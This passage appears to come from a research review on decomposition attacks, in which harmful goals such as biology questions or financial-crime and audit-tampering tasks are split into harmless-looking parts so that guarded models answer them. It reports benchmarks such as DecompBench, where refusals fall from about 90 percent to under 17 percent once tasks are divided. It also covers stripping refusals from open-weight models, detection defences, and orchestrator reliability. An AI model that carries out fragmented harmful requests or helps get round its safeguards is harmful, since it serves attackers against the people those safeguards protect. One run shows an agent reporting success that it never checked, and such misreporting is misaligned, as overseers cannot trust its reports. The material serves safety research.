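With five retrieved questions to read, Llama-3.1-8B correctly flagged 843 of 1,102 questions from harmful tasks and wrongly flagged 81 of 903 from harmless ones. At those rates, if one question in a hundred came from a harmful task, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. Using a larger model did not clearly improve the results. With Qwen3-14B instead of Qwen3-8B, false flags fell from 78 to 32, but correct flags also fell from 817 to 645.

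Researchers then hid the test questions among 50,000 real user queries. The retriever's top result came from the right task about 96 percent of the time, but this fell to 77 percent when they added five close matches from other tasks for each question. In the hardest version, no retriever scored above 62 percent on questions from harmful tasks, while all of them scored at least 88 percent on harmless ones. The defence also requires a provider to store and search private conversations, and it cannot find parts the attacker sent to another company.

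### Better plans

Brown and colleagues' trained version of Qwen2.5-7B provides the clearest evidence about an attacker's planner. It raised the score by about five points when GPT-5 answered the questions. Across seven answering models, the revised attack's effect ranged from a one-point loss with o3-mini to a 17-point gain with o3. Not all of this is due to training, since the revised attack also divided questions into more parts.

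Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in a different setting in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*. The attacker is an employee or contractor who sends one routine-sounding request to the company's AI system. The system's orchestrator divides the request into three steps that each look acceptable but together break company policy. For example, one step might collect customer records and another might publish a report to an outside service. The company's system does all the planning and joining for the attacker.

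In 14 business scenarios, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b produced a plan that broke policy in 10 (71 percent), and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 5 (36 percent). Ahad and colleagues conclude that stronger orchestrators make the attack more successful. Part of the difference arises because Llama produced a usable plan in only 9 scenarios, and 56 percent of those plans broke policy.

The comparison involves only two models. Llama and gpt-oss-20b both succeeded in five scenarios, and gpt-oss-20b alone succeeded in five more, which are the only evidence of a difference. If the two models were equally likely to be the one that succeeded in each of those five, the same model would succeed in all of them about one time in sixteen. A more serious problem is that gpt-oss-20b also wrote the 14 requests, so it may have planned better partly because the wording suited it. Its success rate was 44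 percent with requests that the researchers wrote for 16 scenarios.

The result also applies poorly to a program that an attacker runs. The company's orchestrator already has access to the company's data and tools, and it classified none of its own plans as sensitive when Ahad and colleagues asked. An attacker's orchestrator has to be given the harmful goal and usually has no such access. In both settings, though, a request can fail because the planner never produces a workable plan, and better planners should fail this way less often.

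Ahad and colleagues recommend checking the whole plan before any step runs. They report that two checks together detected all ten successful attacks and flagged none of the eight harmless plans. However, an attack counted as successful only if one of those checks, a judge model, had already called the plan unsafe, so the perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks. The other check, a fixed set of rules about where data may flow, is a fairer test. It flagged nine of the ten attacks and none of the harmless plans. The pipeline was a simulation, so no data moved.

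### Stronger models that plan and join

The most useful results on the composer come from a further experiment in which Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with four much larger open-weight models. Each model divided each biology question into six parts, received answers from GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 2.5, and chose a final option. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the uplift, in percentage points, over the same model asked directly.

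| Model that plans and joins | Alone | With GPT-5's answers | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5's answers | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 34 | 71 | 37 | 81 | 47 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 26 | 83 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 10 | 88 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 0 | 85 | 12 |

With GPT-5 answering, all four models score between 71 and 78 percent, far above the 45 percent that Qwen2.5-7B reached. But the uplift ranges from 0 to 37 points, almost entirely because the models differ in how well they do alone.

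Llama's large uplift is misleading. Llama and Kimi K2 score low without GPT-5 partly because they refused many of the questions. Both are open-weight models, so an attacker could remove the refusals, which would raise their scores without GPT-5 and shrink the uplift. GPT-5 adds between zero and ten points to the two Qwen models' scores, which is a better estimate of what it adds to a large model that doesn't refuse.

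The zero gain for Qwen3-235B also calls for some caution. Brown and colleagues had no experts to supply the correct answers, so they kept only questions on which DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all agreed, which favours Qwen3 when it answers alone. The zero has an error bar of six points, and Gemini's answers added 12 points. GPT-5's refusals may partly explain why its answers added less than Gemini's.

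### When the composer no longer needs the fragments

These results suggest that a model that can combine the answers well may know enough to do without them, because both tasks draw on much of the same knowledge. Someone who notices that the robot has no driver circuit and that a larger battery calls for different motors probably didn't need to ask which motor to buy. Brown and colleagues' composer could use its general knowledge alongside the answers. Qwen3-235B could have scored 73 percent without using anything GPT-5 wrote.

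Suppose three composers of increasing strength complete 5, 40 and 80 percent of a set of tasks alone, and 15, 70 and 85 percent with a strong model's answers. The total rises each time, but the uplift from the answers goes from 10 points to 30 and then down to 5. The weakest composer gains little because it can make little use of the answers, while the strongest can already complete most of the tasks alone. Decomposition helps composers of intermediate strength most, as it does when a person combines the answers.

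If this is right, a better composer removes both the recomposition bottleneck and much of the reason for the attack, because an unskilled attacker with a strong unguarded model would simply ask it for the result. Potential victims would be no safer, since their risk depends on the attacker's total capability rather than on the uplift. Defences that watch for suspicious groups of questions would also be weaker, because the attacker would send fewer questions to a guarded model, or none. The argument assumes that such an attacker can get a strong unguarded model, and the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months.

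### Complementary strengths

Stronger models may still be good at different things. Brown and colleagues imagine an unguarded model that knows more than a guarded one but reasons less consistently over long tasks, so an attacker would benefit from using both. A building contractor can similarly coordinate an electrician and a plumber without being able to do either job. Even identical models can complement each other if the provider runs its copy on faster hardware or connects it to better tools. An attacker whose computer produces one token a second would gain a great deal from a service that produces a hundred.

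Several experiments with harmless tasks support this reply. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trained a model with eight billion parameters to coordinate stronger models and other tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored higher at any given budget than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 in the same role. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) describes another trained coordinator that beat the best single baseline on every task tested. Its gains were around 3 percent on two difficult science and mathematics benchmarks.

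Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, come closer to separating the role of planning from that of carrying out sub-tasks. They kept Gemini-3-Flash as the model that carried out the sub-tasks and varied the orchestrator, which planned the work and wrote the final answer but could not use the working tools itself. They tested the system on GAIA, a set of practical questions that require research and several steps of reasoning. Gemini-3-Flash alone, in a standard agent loop, answered 49 percent correctly. With a small Qwen3-8B orchestrator, the system answered 57 percent correctly, or 68 percent after the orchestrator had trained on examples of good coordination. With a strong orchestrator, it answered 80 percent correctly.

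A small orchestrator can add something to a much stronger model, but a stronger orchestrator adds a lot more. The 11-point gain from training is good news for people who want to use small orchestrators, which unfortunately includes attackers. The orchestrator both planned the subtasks and joined the answers, so we can't tell which of the two improved.

Other results make complementarity look harder to achieve. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a small trial of 13 mixed teams on a web research benchmark. Teams that mixed models under a central orchestrator averaged 12.6 points below teams that used only the strong model. However, an attacker whose strong model refuses to orchestrate cannot use a team of only strong models.

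In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), the size of the helper models hardly mattered. An 8B orchestrator that reasoned before acting scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 percent on GAIA with helpers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. If an attack followed the same pattern, stronger helpers would add almost nothing until the orchestrator improved. However, these scores are low, and much stronger systems may not have the same weakness.

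All of these orchestrators could also tell the helpers what the work was for, send them the relevant background and ask for exactly what was missing. An attacker can't do this, because each question in a decomposition attack has to make sense without revealing the purpose. The answers are therefore likely to fit together less well, and a small orchestrator that does well on harmless tasks may do worse in an attack.

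### Changing only the composer

None of these experiments varies only the composer on open-ended tasks. Liao and colleagues kept the composer fixed. Brown and colleagues changed the composer and planner together, as did Ruan and colleagues, and both teams used questions with short answers.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on harmless software projects that a computer can test automatically. One planner would divide each project into self-contained questions, and a strong model would produce a single set of answers. Researchers would then give those same answers to composers ranging from small models to the strongest available, and count how many finished programs pass the tests. The planner should come from a different model family than the composers, so that the questions do not happen to suit one of them.

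Each composer would also have to attempt the projects without the answers. If stronger composers pass more tests with the answers and the gap between the two conditions stays wide, joining is improving as a separate skill and the fragments still matter. If the gap closes because the composers succeed alone, the substitution argument holds for those projects. If scores with the answers stop rising while many programs still fail, the saved answers are probably what limits the scores, and letting the composers ask follow-up questions would test that.

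## Agents that combine their work in a shared workspace

In the experiments described so far, a composer read a set of answers and wrote a result from them. Agents that can edit files, run programs and change a database in a shared workspace can skip much of that step, because each agent continues from the work the previous one saved there. Similarly, two people who write in the same document don't need a third to merge their drafts, although they can still contradict each other.

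In symbols, a workspace starts in some state s₀, and each sub-task Xᵢ changes it:

sᵢ = A(Xᵢ, sᵢ₋₁), and Y = sₙ

Here A is the agent that carries out the part, and n is the number of parts. The result is the final state of the workspace. This kind of attack has no separate composing step but still needs integration skill, because whoever plans the parts must arrange for each part to leave in the workspace what a later part needs, and the agents must find it and use it correctly.

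### The loop on a small project

An orchestrator usually works in rounds. In the system that *E³-Orch* (2026) describes, each round pursues an intermediate goal, and the orchestrator then decides whether to start another or stop. A round has five steps: plan, dispatch, act, inspect and revise.

Suppose a village library wants software that records loans and prints a list of overdue books every Monday. The orchestrator plans three parts: a database of books and loans, a form in which staff record loans, and a program that prints the list. It then assigns the parts to agents, telling each agent which files to read and where to save its work. It assigns the database first because the form and the list depend on it. Dividing the work and assigning it both belong to the first integration job, planning the parts.

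One agent then creates the database and stores dates with the year first. Another opens the database, reads the date format and writes a form that matches, so it reconciles the two pieces of work without the orchestrator. The agent writing the list finds that the database has no field for the date a book is returned, and adds one.

The orchestrator tests the work by recording ten invented loans, returning three of the books and printing the list. The returned books are still on the list because the form was made before the new field was added and never fills it in. The orchestrator revises the plan by adding a part in which an agent updates the form, and another round begins.

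Each agent could see what the others had left, so the agents could do some of the reconciling and gap-filling as they worked. But the agent that filled the gap also caused the fault, and nobody could have noticed the fault from the list program alone.

### DecompBench

Kothamasu and colleagues tested attacks of this form with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in an office-style computer environment with services such as a database, code hosting, file storage and chat. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records, and the rest fall into six other categories. Each task involves 2.6 services on average and seven at most.

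The researchers wrote 101 task templates by hand. Each template is a graph of abstract steps, with arrows showing which steps need the output of others. A program filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 ordinary operations, such as reading a table or posting a message, and GPT-4o described the resulting goal in plain language. For the attack, GPT-4o also divided each description into three to nine parts, six on average.

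Seven agents attempted every harmful task both whole and as a sequence of parts. The researchers cleared the agent's memory between parts, so it could learn what had already happened only from the workspace. They then checked the environment for the changes a successful attack must produce, such as a new row in a table. Fixed rules decided three quarters of the checks, and the rest relied at least partly on GPT-4o's judgment. Full success required passing every check, which is a much stricter standard than choosing the right option in a multiple-choice test.

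The table gives percentages of the 253 tasks. The "refused" column for divided tasks includes any task in which the agent refused at least one part.

| Agent | Whole: refused | Whole: full success | Divided: refused | Divided: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 68.1 |
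| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 42.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 15.7 | 1.8 | 32.0 |

Six of the agents refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of the tasks when given them whole, and fully completed at most 2.8 percent. When given them in parts, they refused 5.5 to 16.6 percent and completed 42.7 to 68.3 percent. The exception was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model that refused relatively few whole tasks.

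Qwen's results suggest that dividing tasks does more than avoid refusals. Of the tasks it did not refuse, Qwen completed about 21 percent when they were whole and 33 percent when they were divided. GPT-4o's plan may have helped, but the gap may also exist because the whole tasks that Qwen refused differed in difficulty from the rest.

To confirm that the tasks were hard, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the undivided versions to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed. It refused nothing, completed none of the 253 tasks and passed 5.9 percent of the checks. The best attack has an uplift of 68 points over this baseline, which is low. The open-weight GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed would be a fairer baseline, but nobody tested that version. With its refusals intact, GLM-5.3 completed 7 of the 26 undivided tasks that it did not refuse, which suggests that the fairer baseline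 would be well above zero.

### Why the divided tasks failed

When GPT-4o had divided the tasks, refusals accounted for only 2.8 to 32.1 percent of failures, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent attempted the work and got something wrong, so competence was a bigger obstacle than safeguards.

No single cause accounted for more than 30 percent of any agent's execution failures, and misusing a service was the most common cause for four of the seven agents. In one run, the agent understood what to write to a table but kept sending commands with a mistyped column name or a badly formatted value until it ran out of steps. Other agents could not find the right table, or lost information between parts.

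In one of these runs, joining the parts failed because an agent misread a reply and passed on the wrong value, which every later part relied on. The agent reported success throughout because it never checked one part's output before starting the next. A person who compared the saved value with the reply would have caught the mistake.

In 198 execution failures by GPT-5-mini, the first error was in the final third of the parts 57 percent of the time, in the first third 28 percent and in the middle third 15 percent. Success showed no consistent trend with the number of parts. Longer chains give errors more chances to accumulate, but the longer tasks may also have differed in other ways that hid this effect.

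GPT-5-mini passed 87 percent of all checks but fully completed only 68 percent of the tasks, so it must have partly finished many of the tasks it failed. As with the scripts that Jones and colleagues generated, someone able to test and repair this partial work would gain more from it than an unskilled attacker would. Some of the recomposition bottleneck may therefore remain, even though nobody has to join the parts by hand.

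### Stronger agents that completed fewer tasks

GPT-5.6-sol completed 48 percent of the divided tasks, while the smaller GPT-5-mini completed 68 percent. Claude Opus 5 completed 43 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 68 percent. Kothamasu and colleagues ran the large models only once, but the small models' scores varied by about two points between runs, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

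The stronger models refused more often, which explains part of the difference. Of the 20-point gap between the OpenAI models, about 11 points come from extra refusals and 9 from extra execution failures. Of the 25-point gap between the Anthropic models, about 8 points come from refusals and 17 from execution failures. Among tasks with no refusal, Opus 5 completed 50 percent, while Haiku 4.5 completed 73 percent.

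Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the execution failures to overthinking, based on reading records of the runs, but they do not report how often it occurred. A strong model might also respond to an odd-looking instruction by doing something more sensible than following it literally, which the checks would count as a failure. The published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

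The result does not show that stronger models are worse at combining work, because the agents received narrow instructions from GPT-4o, a much older model, and had no say in the plan. If a strong model's main advantage is in planning and revising, it had little chance to use that advantage in this test.

### What the benchmark supplied in advance

Kothamasu and colleagues designed their tasks to be divisible, and real goals may be harder to divide. They also tested three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier benchmark whose tasks come from existing safety tests. When those tasks were split into parts, GPT-5-mini succeeded 49 percent of the time and Haiku 4.5 succeeded 45 percent, compared with 68 percent for each on DecompBench. Qwen succeeded more often on MT-AgentRisk (51 percent) than on DecompBench (32 percent), so the two benchmarks differ in more than the design of their tasks.

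The splitter also received a description of the environment, which gave it knowledge that an outsider usually lacks. In the library project, this would be like writing each agent's instructions after someone else had listed every file and every field in the database. The splitter planned the parts without seeing the hand-written graphs, and this is fairly good evidence that an older model can plan a short attack on a system it knows about.

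Finally, GPT-4o decided how to split the task before the agent began. No orchestrator checked the workspace or revised the plan, so only the first three steps of the loop ran. The results probably understate what a full scaffold could do, because an orchestrator that inspected each part's output could repeat a failed part or add a missing one. But it would have to recognise the failure first, and it could make new mistakes while repairing it.

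### When several agents beat one

Research on ordinary tasks gives a better idea of how well the full loop works. It usually compares a team of agents with a single agent doing the whole job. An attacker may not be able to use a single agent, because one with safeguards may refuse the whole job, but the comparison still shows the benefits and drawbacks of coordination.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compares single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations with matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, teams under an orchestrator raised the average score from 35 to 63 percent, because different agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than single agents, which averaged 57 percent. Teams with an orchestrator averaged 28 percent, and teams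 whose members never communicated averaged 17 percent. A single agent could craft an item in three moves, while a team wasted effort by having one agent look up the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see. Across all benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

An orchestrator caught some errors. Cases where an agent overlooked something already established fell to 8.3 percent, from between 15.8 and 25.2 percent for single agents. Contradictions fell to 9.1 percent, from between 12.3 and 18.7 percent. Preventing these errors is the work of filling gaps and reconciling parts. The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams without communication and 4.4-fold in teams with an orchestrator, but those two figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1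 to 1.3.

The paper proposes a rule that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 percent of the time. The evidence for the exact threshold is weak, because the interaction behind it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent with sole access to the database, and an adviser on company policy. It scored 28 points below a single agent on average, and 13 and 22 points below in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. It also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database.

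However, the orchestrator planned without seeing descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent exactly followed only about a quarter of its orders to change records. The result is therefore weak evidence against orchestrators in general, but it shows how much can go wrong when one agent plans and another acts.

Teams of agents look better when they are allowed to use more computing than a single agent. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 directed subagents running Claude Sonnet 4, and the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90 percent on the company's own research tasks. Such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that when both have the same number of tokens for thinking, single agents match or beat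 teams on questions that require several steps of reasoning. It attributes this to agents losing information when they pass messages, whereas a single agent has access to all of it.

The most recent evidence, on building whole programs, comes from *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), which let an agent delegate work to subagents that shared its files. On randomly chosen tasks, delegating raised the pass rate on hidden tests by only 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. A single agent with the same budget did as well or better.

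In their results, working in parallel also produced the modules sooner but did not speed up joining them. On one benchmark, the tests call each module separately, and after five minutes the team had passed 47 percent of them and the single agent 17 percent. On the other benchmark, the tests run the whole program, and neither had passed any. Those tests cannot pass until an agent writes the file that connects the modules, and the team got to that file later than the single agent did.

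Subagents helped more on hard tasks, where they added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of this gain came from extra checking. When Lyu and colleagues told a single agent to examine a working copy of the target program first, its score rose by 6.7 points. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, subagents added only 2.8 points, apparently because the single agent already worked longer and checked more before stopping.

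In much longer coding runs, agents that restarted with an empty memory made faster early progress than agents that kept their long conversation. Clearing an agent's memory, as DecompBench did, may therefore help in some ways as well as hurt. But the coding agents could read notes about the overall goal, and an agent in a decomposition attack must not learn that goal.

### Many agents on the same code

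Companies have also tried shared workspaces on a much larger scale. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents on one project. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three would have, and they avoided difficult work. Cursor then made some agents planners and others workers, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Over nearly a week, this system wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser.

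Cursor had also created a separate integrator to resolve conflicts, but removed it because it slowed the other agents down. The workers could already handle conflicts themselves. This is direct evidence that agents can do some of the composer's work as they go. However, Lin gives no test results for the browser, and a million lines of code can contain many mistakes. Cursor told Fortune (2026) that models can now stay coherent for much longer than in earlier experiments of this kind.

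Resolving conflicts between files is easier than making the combined program work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents two features to add to the same software. The agents could send each other messages but worked on separate copies, which the researchers merged at the end. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half the rate of one agent adding both features. Messaging reduced conflicts in the merged code but did not raise the success rate. Agents often sent vague or late messages, broke commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing.

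A project at Anthropic shows where human skill can still matter when agents combine their own work. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agents had no orchestrator. Each claimed a task, worked on its own copy and merged the result into a shared repository, resolving frequent conflicts. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 in costs, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system's kernel.

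The agents got stuck on that kernel because it was one undivided task. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with an established compiler and leaving each agent a different selection of files, so that they could find separate bugs. Most of Carlini's effort went into such tests and feedback. The agents combined the work, but an expert had worked out how they could tell whether they were succeeding. An attacker without that expertise would need the orchestrator to design the tests as well, and some goals have no established program to compare against.

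### How good the orchestrator must be

An attacker's orchestrator may be weaker than the agents it directs. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that, on a web research benchmark, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents in all three model families. An attacker who can use only one strong model may therefore be better off using it for the subagents than for the orchestrator.

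*SwarmResearch* (2026) offers evidence in the other direction. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to direct agents running the weaker MiniMax-M2.5, because MiniMax struggled in the directing role. That role was very limited, since the directing model only chose which earlier attempt each agent should continue from and could not write instructions.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 400 tasks in which the orchestrator could not use tools and had to rely on subagents. A language model separately scored how well the orchestrator divided the work, delegated it and combined the results. Combining received the lowest scores overall, and weaker models had particular trouble with it. This supports the idea that combining work is a bottleneck for models as well as people, at least when an orchestrator has to assemble separate reports. It is weaker evidence about workspaces in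 which each agent builds on the last one's files.

Developers are now training models specifically to orchestrate other agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 coordinated steps. Yet when Gao and colleagues asked orchestrators to fill in large tables from their subagents' web searches, Kimi K2.5 scored only 12 percent. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 39 percent, and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B scored 35 percent.

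## Errors in long chains of steps and what checking can repair

An orchestrator that can combine two pieces of work may still fail at a job with twenty, because each step is another chance to spoil the result. How much this limits an unskilled attacker depends on how often each step succeeds and whether the orchestrator catches its mistakes. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate, and measurements of AI agents show where it is wrong.

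### How reliable each step must be

Suppose a job has n steps, all of them have to be right, and the chance p of getting a step right does not depend on the other steps. The whole job then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps at 95 percent each, that is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. For the whole job to succeed with probability S, each step needs p = S^(1/n). A 20-step job needs 96.6 percent per step to succeed half the time and 99.5 percent to succeed nine times in ten. A 100-step job needs 99.9 percent per step to succeed nine times in ten.

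When a model already gets almost every step right, small gains in accuracy greatly increase the number of steps it can finish in a row. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has even odds of finishing 69 in a row, while one that gets 99.9 percent right has even odds of finishing 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

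Checking changes the arithmetic. Suppose the program checks each step before moving on, and repeats the step if it fails the check. The checker passes all correct work and catches a share c of the errors. An attempt can be right and accepted, with probability p, or wrong and accepted, with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). Otherwise the program tries again. The share of accepted steps that are right is therefore

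p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

With p at 0.95 and c at 0.9, p′ is 0.95/0.955, or 99.5 percent. Although the model is no better at the work itself, the 20-step job now succeeds about 90 percent of the time, up from about 36 percent without checking. The program needs only about 21 attempts to get through the 20 steps.

This is close to the best case for automated joining. It generously assumes that errors are independent, the checker never rejects good work, retries are unlimited, and the plan is right.

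### Relaxing the assumptions

Errors can be related in two ways, with opposite effects. In one, mistakes cluster in the harder jobs, which lets more jobs succeed overall. Suppose every job has 20 steps, and each step succeeds 99 percent of the time in half the jobs and 91 percent of the time in the other half. The average step succeeds 95 percent of the time, but 48 percent of the jobs succeed without any checking, compared with 36 percent if every step had a 95 percent chance of success.

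Retries help less, however, if the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose three of the five percentage points of error come from steps the model always gets wrong, perhaps because it lacks a fact. Repeating such a step only gives the checker more chances to let a wrong answer through. With the same checker, the job's success rate falls from 90 percent to 52 percent.

Results on real tasks suggest that this kind of repetition is common. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, runs each task several times. On tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Retrying could help only with the tasks it sometimes solved. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which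 the runs in 83 percent of METR's sets all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent if runs had been independent.

The checker can also miss the same kinds of errors as the worker, especially if the same model fills both roles. If the checker catches half the errors instead of nine in ten, the 20-step job succeeds 59 percent of the time.

False alarms do little harm when the program can retry without limit. If the checker also rejects a fifth of all correct work, the job still succeeds 88 percent of the time, and the program makes about 26 attempts instead of 21. False alarms do more harm when retries are limited. If each step gets only one retry, the job succeeds 86 percent of the time with no false alarms. If the checker rejects a fifth of correct work and the program gives up after a second rejection, the job succeeds only 28 percent of the time, which is worse than having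 no checker. If the program keeps the second attempt regardless, the job succeeds 71 percent of the time.

Checking each step doesn't fix a bad plan. Suppose one plan in five for the village library's software leaves out something necessary, such as a way to record returned books. Even if the agents carry out every step perfectly, the software will work at most 80 percent of the time. If the steps together succeed 90 percent of the time, that falls to 72 percent. A test of the finished software can catch the omission. If the test catches nine in ten failures, and the program starts again with a new plan after each one it catches, the success rate rises to about 96 percent. But a model that left out returned books in one plan may well leave them out in the next.

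### From steps to time horizons

Nobody knows how many steps a real job has, because one person may count as a single step what another counts as ten. METR instead measures tasks by working time. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, so the time horizon measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the agent runs.

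Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule explained METR's early results about as well as the curve METR had used. Under this rule, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in human time. If h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, an agent's chance of completing a task falls with the task's length according to the formula for radioactive decay. The half-life, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The model assumes that every step must succeed, but it doesn't require anyone to define where each step begins and ends. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

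Suppose an agent completes tasks of length h half the time, and its developer wants it to complete them 95 percent of the time. By the same formula, the agent's new 50 percent horizon, h′, must satisfy 2^(−h/h′) = 0.95, so h′ = h / log₂(1/0.95), which is about 13.5 times h. The horizon must therefore double about 3.75 times.

METR's data suggest that the distance may be greater. In the paper that introduced the measure, Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. Ord's formula predicts a gap of about three. METR's own curve can match the larger gap:

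S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A fourfold gap gives β = 1, and a sixfold gap gives about 0.77. For these values of β, raising the success rate from 50 to 95 percent on tasks of the same length requires a horizon 19 to 45 times longer, or 4.2 to 5.5 doublings.

### What current horizons imply

METR's latest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show that public models reach 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, 3.75 doublings take 13 or 14 months, and 5.5 take 20 months.

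The table uses the two formulas to convert a 27-hour horizon into horizons at higher success rates, assuming that the gaps Kwa and colleagues found in early 2025 still hold.

| Success rate wanted | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, fourfold gap | METR's curve, sixfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 3.0 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 95% | 2.0 hours | 1.4 hours | 36 minutes |
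| 99% | 23 minutes | 16 minutes | 4 minutes |

If the library's software takes a skilled programmer 16 hours, an agent with this horizon has a 66 percent chance of finishing it under Ord's formula. For a 95 percent chance, the job would have to be one that takes the programmer two hours or less. The bottom row is the least reliable. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

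The horizon estimates are uncertain. In a January note, METR (2026) stressed that its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours and 49 minutes, had a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a March note, METR (2026) explained that the suite then had only about 230 tasks, so the kinds of task that happened to be common at a given length often shifted the estimates by a factor of two in either direction. The November results use new and longer tasks, which should reduce the uncertainty at the top of the range.

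Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more secure than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in an outside reanalysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Some doublings also take more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

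The more important caveat for an attacker is the kind of task tested. METR describes the tasks as mostly software, machine learning and computer security work that is self-contained, well specified and can be scored by a program. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole.

Figures from inside AI companies also support this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the 80 percent horizons that OpenAI and Google have published for their own research work. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies company figures of roughly 12 and 9 minutes. Much of this gap comes from the extrapolation, because a measured 50 percent horizon of 27 hours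 implies an 80 percent horizon of only about 5 to 9 hours. That is still at least twenty times what the companies report. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would greatly shorten an 80 percent horizon, and Naam discusses this objection.

Dividing a job doesn't remove the limit set by an agent's time horizon either. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are unconnected. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. An attacker who divides a task sends out the unconnected parts, but the orchestrator still has to do the work that depends on remembering earlier steps.

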